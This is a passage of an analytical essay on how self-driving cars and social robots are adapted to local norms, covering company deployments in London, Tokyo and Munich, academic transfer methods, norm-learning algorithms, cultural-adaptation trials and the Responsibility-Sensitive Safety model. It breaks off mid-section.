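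### Preparing for London, Tokyo and Munich

Companies entering new countries now describe local adaptation as routine, though they rarely publish what they adapted. Nissan, however, once openly proposed adapting its cars to local behaviour. In Auto Express' *Nissan driverless car tech will adapt to local driving habits*, the company's anthropologists describe studying traffic and pedestrians to find patterns that engineers could program. Maarten Sierhuis, who directed the research centre, said that what is socially acceptable in São Paulo isn't in Silicon Valley.

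Most of the work Waymo has described in London involves learning to interpret local signals. Saswat Panigrahi, its chief product officer, told Koopman that sirens and the meanings of flashing and steady lights vary from city to city. The company trains with local police months in advance, and if a car can't determine whether someone has the authority to wave it through a red light, it can contact a remote operator. Waymo is also learning where passengers want to get out. Some want to be dropped right outside the pub, and others a block away when the street is crowded.

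Gathering this knowledge has already annoyed residents of Shoreditch, in east London, who complained that test cars kept reversing down a narrow street at night. Panigrahi explained that the cars were collecting data and that an ordinary service would rarely send so many there. Waymo now avoids the street because it has enough data from the area, not because it decided the residents were right.

In Tokyo, Waymo relies on professional drivers. Its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* announces a driverless service with the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO, if regulators approve. Nihon Kotsu's trained crews have supervised the cars on Tokyo's narrow streets and in dense crowds, and Nihon Kotsu's president says its drivers helped the system adapt to the city's roads. The partners plan to start with a small fleet and grow to about 100 vehicles.

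Taxi drivers are a sensible choice of teacher because they know the streets and their employer holds them to a standard of service. But they are only one of several groups with a stake in how the cars drive. In the Lebanese survey, professional drivers reported more violations than other people did, and taxi drivers anywhere have reasons to stop where passengers want and to keep moving. Nihon Kotsu's drivers may be much more careful than those in the survey. This would be easier to judge if Waymo published which of the cars' habits the drivers had corrected, and whether any Tokyo pedestrians or cyclists had been able to challenge the drivers' corrections.

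Momenta, a Chinese company, has given a somewhat fuller account of its work in Munich, where it began a public trial with Uber on 18 November 2026. DoNews' *方向盘自己转动的下午* (2026) ("The afternoon the steering wheel turned by itself") is a promotional article based on interviews with the company's engineers. The engineers started with the model Momenta uses elsewhere and trained it on data from German roads, including signals, cycle lanes and tram tracks. They say the harder part was learning who goes first and how much room people leave one another. When the car turns or merges, they want it to give pedestrians and cyclists enough space and time, without forcing its way in or hesitating.

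Wayve's 90-city tour suggests that one model can handle many cities under supervision without local retraining, but Momenta's work suggests that a commercial service still needs local tuning. Neither company has published the results needed for a fair comparison, such as how much room its cars leave cyclists before and after local training, or how that compares with the room Munich's drivers leave.

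Munich may soon offer a better comparison, because Waymo has named it and London among its first European deployments. If both services run there, the same cyclists will encounter robotaxis from two companies that learned the city's habits separately, and can see whether both companies learned the same ones.

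## How can a car trained in one place be fitted to another?

Academic researchers have been more open than Waymo or Momenta about how they fit cars to new places. They have tried using recordings of local drivers, a label for each city, the local driving handbook, or just a map.

Dong and colleagues interviewed ten specialists from research, consulting, carmaking and government for their 2025 work on socially compliant cars. The specialists said that makers had not yet designed cars to adjust to the norms of different countries. They also thought that most automated cars drive too defensively, miss implicit signals such as a waving hand, cope badly with assertive drivers and anticipate less well than people do. The complaint about defensive driving fits Waymo's cars better before 2025 than after.

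The same researchers then surveyed 90 experts in 29 countries. Respondents judged alignment with local culture the hardest of six abilities to model mathematically. They thought cars needed it, but rated the need to anticipate what other road users will do highest, at 6.29 out of 7. Only one respondent came from the United States, where Waymo runs most of its service. The researchers had drawn up the list of abilities from gaps they had already identified, so high ratings are unsurprising.

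### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation. A program then learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total score over time. Such a function is hard to write for merging because nobody knows how many seconds of delay a driver would accept to spare someone else from braking. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses recordings of what drivers did to search for a reward function that would make those actions the best choice.

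Suppose a driver dislikes both waiting and short gaps. Each second of waiting costs her *c* points, and entering a gap of *g* seconds costs her *r*/*g* points. If the next good gap is *W* seconds away, she should enter when *r*/*g* is less than *cW*, so her critical gap is

(*r*/*c*) / *W* seconds.

An observer sees that she accepts gaps of two seconds or more when the next good one is five seconds away. Her ratio *r*/*c* must then be 10. With the same ratio, on a quieter road where the next good gap is only 2.5 seconds away, she would wait for a gap of at least four seconds. A program that simply copied her two-second minimum would accept gaps there that she would refuse.

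A basic weakness of the method is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Doubling both *r* and *c* leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, and a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which features of the situation count. If they leave out the waiting time, they will conclude that this driver cares twice as much about risk on the quiet road, although only the traffic has changed.

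### Twelve numbers for a driving culture

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to fit a car to a country with few recordings. They divide driving behaviour into an "archetype", which they assume drivers everywhere share, and a set of weights that stands for the local culture. The reward at one moment is

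*R*(*s*, *a*) = Φ(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the driver's action, Φ is a list of 12 numbers describing the two together, and *w* is a list of 12 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the reward. Because a driver also cares about what happens next, the method adds up the expected future values of Φ, counting each step at 90% of the one before. This sum, Ψ, is the archetype, and the long-run value of an action is Ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

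The transfer from Germany works as follows:

1. The researchers set all 12 weights to 1 and train a neural network on German recordings to represent Ψ. Its input is four consecutive snapshots of a car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision in eight directions.
2. The model outputs the car's next acceleration, forwards and sideways. Training reduces the average squared difference between this and what the human driver did, (1/*N*) Σ (*â* − *a*)², where *â* is the model's acceleration and *N* is the number of examples.
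3. They freeze the network and adjust only the weights, using a small sample of Chinese or American recordings.

Refitting 12 numbers takes far less data than retraining a network. Lu and colleagues used 1.33% of the Chinese data and 2.2% of the American data. If those shares are by distance, they amount to about 87 and 111 km of motorway driving.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in time to collision across 100 randomly chosen cases, compared with recordings of human drivers.

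| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model with refitted weights | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Local model, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Local model, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

Refitting the weights clearly brought the German model closer to local drivers on this measure. The comparison with the local models is less informative because they used a different kind of network, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would be with the same network trained from scratch on 1.33% of the Chinese data.

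### Culture or a traffic jam?

The German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second (54 to 162 km/h), and the Chinese and American ones at 0 to 25 metres per second (up to 90 km/h). The Chinese recordings come from a dataset whose title mentions congestion and "traffic jam pilot" systems.

Lu and colleagues also sorted drivers into conservative, moderate and aggressive thirds by their speed and acceleration. The "conservative" Chinese drivers averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. They were almost certainly in a queue, because cautious people don't drive that slowly on an open motorway. The "aggressive" third averaged 54 km/h, about as slow as the German drivers usually went.

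The 12 weights may therefore describe the difference between free-flowing and congested traffic more than the difference between Germany and China. Fitting separate weights to German drivers in heavy and in light traffic would test this. If those two sets differ as much as the German and Chinese weights do, the method has mostly measured traffic. Speed limits could have a similar effect. Lu and colleagues deliberately left regulations, signs and road design out of their study, and they call for research on how regulations and culture act together.

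Other results in the paper make the transfer look less impressive. Without refitting, the German model matched the average speeds of all three Chinese groups to within 0.3 metres per second, probably because its input includes each car's current speed. Refitting brought the distribution of speeds closer to the recordings, but in the American test it made the match on acceleration slightly worse, raising the error from 0.40 to 0.46 metres per second squared.

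The measure of time to collision is also unusual. It normally applies only to vehicles that are getting closer, but Lu and colleagues' formula divides distance by relative speed whether vehicles are approaching or separating, then averages over all neighbouring vehicles. If seven neighbours are at 30 seconds and the eighth is at one second, the average is about 26 seconds, which looks safe. A model can therefore match these averages closely and still get the near misses wrong.

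Even a better measure would score the model on how closely it matches local drivers rather than on how safely it drives. If local drivers follow other cars too closely, the model scores best by doing the same, whether or not anyone approves of it.

Motorway recordings also contain little information about city streets. They include no crossings or oncoming traffic, and the model has no input for pedestrians. The refitted model reproduced how often drivers changed lanes (about 32% of the recorded journeys in China and 29% in the United States), but that doesn't show which gaps drivers took or who had to brake.

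### Telling the car which city it is in

An earlier approach trained one model on many cities and gave it the city's name as an input. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained such a model, AnyD, on about 245,000 samples from ten American cities and Singapore. AnyD also receives a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and it predicts where a human driver would be at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds. The city's name changes how strongly the model responds to each of 512 visual features, so the same green light can lead to different predictions in San Francisco and Pittsburgh.

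Without the city's name, the researchers' own planner predicted positions that were on average 1.16 metres from the actual ones. The full method reduced this to 1.05 metres. About 0.07 of the 0.11-metre improvement came from the part of the network that uses the city, and the rest came from changes to the training objective.

Giving the model the city's name reduced its error in Singapore by 0.07 metres, less than the average, although Singapore was the only city in the data where people drive on the left. If the name had helped mainly by conveying local rules, Singapore should have gained the most. The camera image may already show which side the traffic is on. The name may also have carried information unrelated to driving habits, since different companies recorded different cities with their own vehicles and cameras.

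Zhu and colleagues show an example in which the model waits for a car making a Pittsburgh Left. A city label ought to help with this kind of custom, but a single picture can't show how reliably the model recognises it. They acknowledge that the recordings come from short drives, mostly in the United States. The model can't use a label for a new city until somebody has recorded driving there.

### Giving the car the local handbook

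Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, used written rules instead of recordings. Suppose a driver from California is in New York, plans to turn right on a red light and hears someone honk. Their system, LLaDA, handles this in four steps:

1. A person, or a model that can interpret images, describes the scene and the honk in words.
2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, picks one or two keywords.
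3. The system finds the paragraphs of New York's driving handbook that contain those keywords.
4. GPT-4 uses those paragraphs to rewrite the plan, so that the driver waits unless a sign permits the turn.

The researchers also tested LLaDA with a motion planner that was trained on driving in Singapore and then used in Boston. The planner's average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. These gains are too small to matter much. In a separate survey of 24 people, 83% found LLaDA's instructions very or extremely helpful, but only 70% thought the instructions strictly followed local law.

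A driving handbook mostly contains laws and official advice, not informal norms. A car trained only on Britain's Highway Code would learn when drivers should flash their headlights, but not what many of them mean by it. A handbook is therefore better suited to a uniform policy than to one of following local norms.

Later systems have made the legal part easier to maintain. *DriveMCP* (2026) stores traffic codes, sign tables and units of measurement in a separate, versioned pack for each jurisdiction, including Germany and Britain. A language model looks up the relevant passages, and engineers can add a region without retraining the whole system. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from the text of traffic laws.

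Speed and reliability are still problems. Li and colleagues acknowledged that LLaDA was too slow to use while controlling a moving car, and *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) warns that a language model may invent information. Hu, Fang and colleagues found in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the evidence for language-based driving systems still comes mainly from simulation.

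### Practising on a map

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a car without local recordings or a handbook. They trained a model to imitate drivers in Boston, then let it practise in a simulated Singapore built from a lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density. Copies of the model drove among one another, each earning 1 point for reaching its destination and losing 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the model from straying too far from how it had driven in Boston.

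Before practising, the Boston model reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore scenarios. After practising, the best versions did so in 87% to 94%. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The original model left the road in 36% of scenarios and hit another vehicle in about 4%, and practice reduced both figures to below 1%. Adding 3,200 scenarios with recordings of real Singapore drivers improved the results only modestly.

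This suggests that much of what a car needs to learn about a new city is the city's road layout and the side of the road people drive on. It also gives more reason to suspect that Lu and colleagues' weights capture more than culture. But in the main tests every moving vehicle was a copy of the same model, and copies can converge on any behavior that works among them. The merging game had two stable outcomes, and a model tied to Boston's drivers may well produce Boston's outcome in Singapore. Wang and colleagues also say that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map.

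### One model trained on many countries

Companies can now also train one large model on data from so many places that a new city differs little from what the model was trained on. The most publicised results are Wayve's. According to UKTN (2025), its software matched its British performance in the United States after the company had collected 500 hours of American driving data. Autonomous Vehicle International says only that the software approached its British performance, and adds that the work took eight weeks. Training on British, American and German data together worked better in each country than training on local data alone.

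Wayve also reported that its system's performance doubled within a month in Japan, with 1% of the data collected locally, according to EVMagz. A later model, with 2% Japanese data, improved by up to 275% in Japan and up to 150% in Britain. The Japanese data is unlikely to have helped much on British roads, so much of the gain probably came from general improvements to the model.

In a 2026 announcement published by one of its investors, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve says it has driven in more than 500 cities without first tuning its model for any of them. The training data came from more than 70 countries, so the model could already have learned from a country's signs, road markings and drivers before it reached a new city there. Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of transfer works for cities similar enough to the training data, but that places with very different traffic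 still need local recordings.

Academic tests also show that varied training data helps. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), models trained on the more varied of two datasets were tested on the other, and left the road less often than models trained on that other dataset. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) makes a similar case for models that predict how a traffic scene will develop. Better training methods help too. *RoCA* (2025) reduced a Boston-trained model's average path error in Singapore from 0.544 to 0.492 metres without using Singapore data.

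A car can stay on the road and follow a plausible path in 500 cities and still not merge the way local drivers expect. Testing whether it merges as they expect would require measuring which gaps the car takes in each city, which gaps local drivers take, and how often others have to brake for the car or for a local driver.

### What each route needs

Suppose a company wants to bring its car to the city where drivers wait for four-second gaps.

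| Route | What it needs from the new city | Can it learn the four-second habit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refitted weights | A small sample of recorded driving | Yes, if the sample includes merges |
| City label | Enough recordings to train on that city | Yes, but perhaps only as a citywide average |
| Handbook | The written rules | Only if someone has written the habit down |
| Practice on a map | A lane map, speed limits and traffic density | Not reliably, because the copies learn from one another |
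| Model trained on many countries | Nothing if the city is familiar enough, otherwise local recordings | Possibly, if similar places are in its training data |

The company could combine these routes by taking the law from the handbook, the road layout from the map, and only the informal norms from recordings. It would then need less local data.

A small sample has to cover different junctions and times of day, though, because local habits can vary with both. If Lu and colleagues drew their 1.33% at random from all the Chinese recordings, it covered more conditions than the first 87 km a company records in a new city, which might all come from one road on one rainy morning.

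## Can a robot learn what people approve of, and not only what they do?

A car that learns from recordings of local drivers also picks up habits that few residents find acceptable, such as speeding in Finnish towns. It learns what people do (the descriptive norm) but needs other evidence to learn what they approve of (the injunctive norm).

Some roboticists have tried to make machines store norms as explicit rules, separate from the behaviour the machines observe. Most of this work concerns libraries, care homes and corridors, where a mistake usually causes annoyance rather than injury.

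### What a robot would need to know

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a given context, provided that enough people follow it and enough people demand it of one another. They call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. Queuing for coffee is a norm because enough people do it and demand it of others. Many people also put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it, so it is only a widespread preference.

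A robot that understands norms would estimate how common a behaviour is separately from how strongly people demand or forbid it. It needs to know how strong each norm is, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", so that when two norms conflict it can break the weaker one. It also has to recognise where it is. When researchers asked people what a person is supposed to do in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene.

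By this definition, a rolling stop that nobody demands is not a norm, however common it is. But the definition also excludes "stop for pedestrians" in a city where drivers rarely do it, even if most residents want them to. Bicchieri's account avoids this problem because it allows a norm to exist while people ignore it. For a robot, separate estimates of prevalence and demand are more useful than the label "norm", since low prevalence combined with high demand is a clear warning against copying local behavior.

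Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence about norms: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Instructions are rare. Behaviour reveals little about prohibitions, and it reflects desires as well as norms. At a beach, many people queue at the ice-cream stand and many people eat ice cream, but only the queuing follows a norm. One clue is that queuing inconveniences the person who does it and benefits others. By that test, a driver who eases off to let someone in is probably following a norm, whereas one who pushes in may just want to get home.

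The same researchers doubt that inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour) is enough on its own. It can't distinguish actions that benefit the individual from those that benefit the community. It also can't recognise that some norms bind only some people, so a robot that watched a classroom would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rules. Finally, it doesn't produce rules that the robot could state, so the robot couldn't explain its actions or notice that two rules conflict.

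They recommend first programming the robot with legal, moral and social norms for its role, then letting it revise them through instruction, observation, people's disapproval and advice it asks for. Their pessimism about machines' ability to understand a scene has become outdated since 2019, but their argument about evidence still holds, because even a robot with perfect vision would see only what people do.

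### A rule with a margin of doubt

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, turned part of this into an algorithm. It stores each norm as a type (obligatory, forbidden or permitted), a context, an action and an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end, α, is the support for the norm so far. The upper end, β, is the most support it could have, given the evidence against it. A robot with no evidence about a norm starts at [0, 1]. The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining uncertain evidence that distinguishes not knowing the chances from knowing that they are even.

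Online, the researchers showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked what one may, must or must not do there. Another 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene, half of them taken from other scenes. The algorithm then processed these yes-or-no judgements one person at a time, as if a robot were walking from a library into a boardroom. It arrived at an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library, which 42% of people considered permitted, and [0.62, 1.00] for talking in the boardroom, which everyone considered permitted.

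A second simulated robot was unsure which room it was in near the door. Its final interval for whether talking was allowed in the library was [0.57, 0.78], so it leaned towards allowing something that most people said was not allowed. Its interval was also narrower than the first robot's, meaning it was more confident, because it had counted the ambiguous observations towards both rooms. A car that confused rush-hour merges with early-morning ones could make the same mistake.

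### Five opinions about a lift

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has to find out whether it may enter an occupied lift. It asks five people, treats them as equally reliable and gives each new answer a weight of 20%. After a yes, the algorithm multiplies both α and β by 0.8 and then adds 0.2 to each. After a no, it only multiplies them by 0.8.

| Answer | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (none yet) | 0 | 1.00 |
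| Yes | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Yes | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| No | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Yes | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| No | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The midpoint is now 0.51, so the robot can't tell whether the next person will mind. The interval has shrunk from 1 to 0.33, but it would have shrunk just as much if all five people had agreed, because every answer multiplies its width by 0.8. Similarly, in Sarathy and colleagues' results, the first robot's interval was between 0.36 and 0.38 wide wherever it had data, whether people were unanimous or split. The width therefore measures how much data the robot has, and only the midpoint shows disagreement. A robot programmed to ask only when its interval is wide would soon stop asking, however badly people disagreed.

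A better rule weighs the delay from asking against the harm of guessing wrong. Suppose asking "May I come in?" delays everyone by five seconds, waiting needlessly for the next lift wastes ten seconds, and an unwelcome entry is as bad as a 20-second delay. The robot should then enter without asking only if α is above 0.75 (1 − 5/20), and wait without asking only if β is below 0.5 (5/10). If the interval is [0.34, 0.67], it should ask.

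Polling more staff may not settle the question, because the five people may have had different situations in mind. Suppose the two who said no were thinking of a lift with a patient on a trolley. If the robot treats that as a separate context and recalculates, it gets [0.49, 1.00] for ordinary lifts and [0, 0.64] for lifts with a patient, and the disagreement disappears. Four more people saying yes to ordinary lifts would then let it enter them unasked, while two more saying no to lifts with a patient would teach it to stay out of those. So when opinions split, the robot should also ask people for their reasons.

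The order of the answers matters too. If the two noes had come first, the same five people would have left the robot at [0.49, 0.82]. Giving recent answers more weight helps when norms are changing, but it also makes the robot's behavior depend on whom it met last. Designers can reduce the weight of each answer, but the robot then learns more slowly.

A more serious weakness of the method is that Sarathy and colleagues let an observed action count as an endorsement, so someone sitting quietly in a library counts as endorsing quiet. That is reasonable in a library, but on a Finnish street every speeding driver would count as endorsing speeding, and the robot would again be imitating what people do. The algorithm learns what people approve of only if it receives their judgements, as it did in the experiment.

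### What complaints add

Short of asking people what they approve of, a robot's most direct evidence is their disapproval. When somebody scolds a queue-jumper, bystanders learn that there is a rule, and the harshness of the scolding suggests how strong it is. Malle and colleagues point out that this evidence appears only after someone has broken the rule. People also express less disapproval in societies where most people comply, and those societies are the best places to train a robot.

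Drivers can complain by honking, but pedestrians and residents can't. A car that took honks and rude gestures as the measure of what people disapprove of would have learned from the Delphi prototype's trip that obeying speed limits is wrong.

People also enforce some rules that seem to have no purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules", meaning that nobody else gains anything material when a person obeys one. A speed limit is an "important rule" because obeying it makes other people safer. Their example of silly rules comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned only the useful steps would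 skip most of this work. But the one man who makes his arrows differently, longer and with bright feathers, is mocked for it and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that such rules help people see whether their group still enforces rules at all. In their model:

1. A group has 100 members. Some are punishers, who punish every violation they witness, and the rest never punish.
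2. Members meet in random pairs, one as the potential victim and one as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher.
3. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when he breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.
4. Punishers pay a small cost at every encounter to show what they are. Members use what they see to update their estimate of the share of punishers, and they can leave the group for good at any time.

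A member who leaves gains and loses nothing, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Suppose the true share is 60%, but some shock has made members unsure of it. In the simulations, each member's belief then has the weight of only two observations, 1.2 of a punisher and 0.8 of a non-punisher. If her next encounter is with a non-punisher, her estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40%, and leaving looks sensible. If nine rules in ten are silly, she has about ten encounters for each one that involves an important rule, so she gets ten observations while risking a loss only once. On average six of the ten will be with punishers, which keeps her estimate at 7.2/12, or 60%.

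The researchers simulated 1,000 groups. After the shock, about three quarters of the groups with 90% silly rules still existed at 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members, whereas groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so that membership was no longer worthwhile, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which the researchers also count as an advantage.

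Silly rules helped only when the loss from signalling was small. When that loss was 0.02 per encounter, stable groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. If 90% of the rules are silly, a punisher bears the loss about ten times for each important encounter, so she loses 0.2 in total and can expect to gain only 0.1. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the argument to simulated agents that learn by trial and error.

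The model leaves out some of what a robot would face. The simulated group members know all the rules from the start, so the model explains what enforcement reveals about a group, not how a newcomer would learn the rules. It also assumes that a punisher enforces silly and important rules alike, and the result depends heavily on this. If the people who grumble at a driver for not waving thanks would do nothing about a drunk driver, their grumbling doesn't show whether the important rules are enforced. Drivers also can't leave traffic as easily as the simulated members can leave their group.

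Still, the distinction helps designers. Important rules tend to vary between places for a reason, but silly ones can vary arbitrarily, so a robot that moves to a new place should expect thank-you signals to change more than the rule against hitting people. When it can't obey every rule, it should drop the silly ones first. It would get this wrong if it gave equal weight to every rule it saw people enforce.

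Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether a large fleet of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would weaken people's confidence in the important ones. If robotaxis made up a tenth of traffic and drivers disregarded how they behaved, drivers would have nine useful observations for every ten they had before, which would hardly matter. The effect would be larger if drivers saw robotaxis ignoring the rules and took it as a sign that people in the city had stopped caring about them.

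### Do AI models already know?

People often write about what they find rude or dangerous, so a model trained on a lot of text and images may have learned a good deal about what they approve of before it is deployed in a building. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions, pick the best justification and identify which actions are sensible. The right answer is to move to dry ground first, which balances safety against helping.

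The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. In 100 tasks examined in detail, over 70% of the models' errors came from reasoning about norms and under 25% from misperceiving the scene. For better models, a larger share of the errors came from deciding which of two norms should take priority. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

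The test's design limits what it can measure, and this will still matter when the current scores are out of date. Two people checked each question and the researchers resolved any disagreement, so every question has one right answer. That makes scoring easy, but it removes cases like the lift, where people disagree. All the annotators were from the United States, so a model could score 100% having learned only what Americans consider appropriate. Rezaei and colleagues warn that norms differ elsewhere.

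GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it could look up the five most similar cases in the collection. On 11 questions about videos from a robot's viewpoint, it went from one correct answer to five, while people got eight. Eleven questions are far too few to establish the size of that gain. The approach would suit a robot that moves between countries, because its makers could replace the American cases with local ones.

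*Reading the Room* (2026) describes a different test, in which language models must learn 48 deliberately arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, purely from how a community interacts. The norms are new, so a model can't succeed by remembering them. A comparable test for robots would show whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar local rule, which EgoNormia can't show.

Tests of robots that move among people need to measure more than how well the robots match human paths. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and responsiveness to context. Researchers can measure some of this, such as how close the robot came to someone, from a recording. Comfort and politeness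 depend on how people perceive the robot, so researchers have to ask them. The principles can also conflict. A robot that lets everyone through a doorway first is polite, but it may become less legible because people can't tell whether it is going to go through.

### How close to stand, and what to talk about

A robot's distance from people seems easy to adapt to local norms, since a designer can set it with one number. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina about how a robot should approach a group. Respondents preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate space, as they would expect a human to. Chinese respondents approved of closer approaches than Americans did, and Argentinians answered more like the Americans.

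A designer who relied on the common belief that Latin Americans stand close together would have been wrong about Argentina. But the survey is weak evidence for choosing a robot's setting for any country. It averaged about 60 people per country, and they answered online without a robot in front of them. They may well feel differently when a real robot approaches.

The CARESSES project gave care-home residents robots with different amounts of cultural knowledge. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 33 residents in England and Japan, of whom 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve had a culturally adapted version of Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. Eleven had a less adapted version and ten had no robot. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks and didn't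 know which version they had.

The adapted robot had information about each resident's background and started with assumptions about that culture. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football or the Second World War, while the less adapted robot might bow and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both robots adjusted to what the resident had told them. The table shows average scores for emotional wellbeing, out of 100.

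| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted robot | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Less adapted robot | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The adapted robot's users did significantly better than residents without a robot (p = 0.019). To show that cultural adaptation helped, they would also have to do better than users of the less adapted robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant advantage there. Most of the difference between the adapted robot's users and the residents without a robot comes from a 15-point fall among the ten people who got no robot, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed. The researchers also compared the groups on 12 outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low by chance about one time in five.

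By the end, residents rated the adapted robot's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the other robot's at 21.3. This small gap suggests that a robot can seem considerate without knowing where someone is from, as long as it listens. But the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit from adaptation, and it mostly tested conversation topics and greetings, not rules that residents would enforce.

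### A national default and a particular person

Once a robot knows something about a person, the national average should lose most of its influence. Suppose people in a country prefer a robot to stop 120 cm away on average, individuals typically differ from that average by 30 cm, and one person's choice varies by about 15 cm from day to day. A resident tells the robot to stop at 80 cm. The best estimate of her usual preference is then 88 cm, only 8 cm from her answer, because her answer gets a weight of 30²/(30² + 15²), or 80%, and the national average gets 20%. In the CARESSES trial, the robot started within three feet of each resident, who then said how close it should be.

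Learning about a person can also produce new stereotypes. If a resident told the adapted robot that he liked sumo, it guessed that he would like other things from Japan. That would sometimes be right, but he may just like wrestling. A wrong guess about music only wastes a minute, but the robot should ask before acting on any default when a mistake could do real harm, such as whether a woman wants a male voice in her bedroom or whether a resident wants information shared with her family.

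A robot also has to work out whom a rule applies to. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* investigates whether people infer this from the evidence, as a good statistician would, and not just from a bias against outsiders. Suppose a hospital robot sees staff stop five people at a door, all of them visitors. If half the people who use the door are visitors, a rule for everyone would produce this pattern only once in 32 times, so the rule probably applies only to visitors. But this reasoning misleads the robot if staff are quicker to challenge some people than others. A robot that watched guards stop mostly foreigners could mistake the guards' prejudice for the rule.

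The residents had stated their own culture, so the CARESSES robots didn't have to guess it. A pavement robot would have to infer it from skin colour, clothes or accent, which would often be wrong and could be insulting even when it was right. It is safer to adapt to the place. A delivery robot in Nagoya can keep to the side of the pavement that people there use, and give everyone it meets the same amount of room until someone steps back or asks for more.

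A slow indoor robot can take a few seconds to stop and ask whether people approve of what it is about to do. A car approaching a merge has about two seconds and cannot ask the driver beside it, so it needs to know beforehand which gaps people accept. Its makers could find out by showing residents video of the car taking gaps of different lengths and asking whether each was acceptable, much as Sarathy and colleagues' participants judged actions in a library. The makers would need to show each merge from both the driver's seat of the car behind and the kerb, because a gap that looks generous from one may look reckless from the other.

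## Which local habits may a car not copy?

Residents who watched such videos might approve of a gap that leaves the driver behind too little room to stop. Their approval would show what people expect, but it wouldn't make the gap safe. A company that adapts its cars within limits therefore can't rely on local opinion to set those limits. Engineers have expressed one limit as a formula. Legislators have set others, mostly in words such as "careful" that leave someone else to choose the numbers.

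### A safe distance, and the numbers inside it

The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. They wanted a mathematical definition of careful driving that a car could check before every manoeuvre. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that they also tried to avoid overly defensive driving and to make it possible to prove that a car follows the definition.

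Under the five rules of RSS, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given it. It must also be careful where it can't see, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. If everyone followed these rules, nobody would crash. If only one car follows them, it may still get hit, but it won't have caused the collision.

The first rule depends on a safe following distance. RSS assumes that the car ahead may suddenly brake as hard as it can, and defines the safe distance as the shortest from which the car behind still stops in time:

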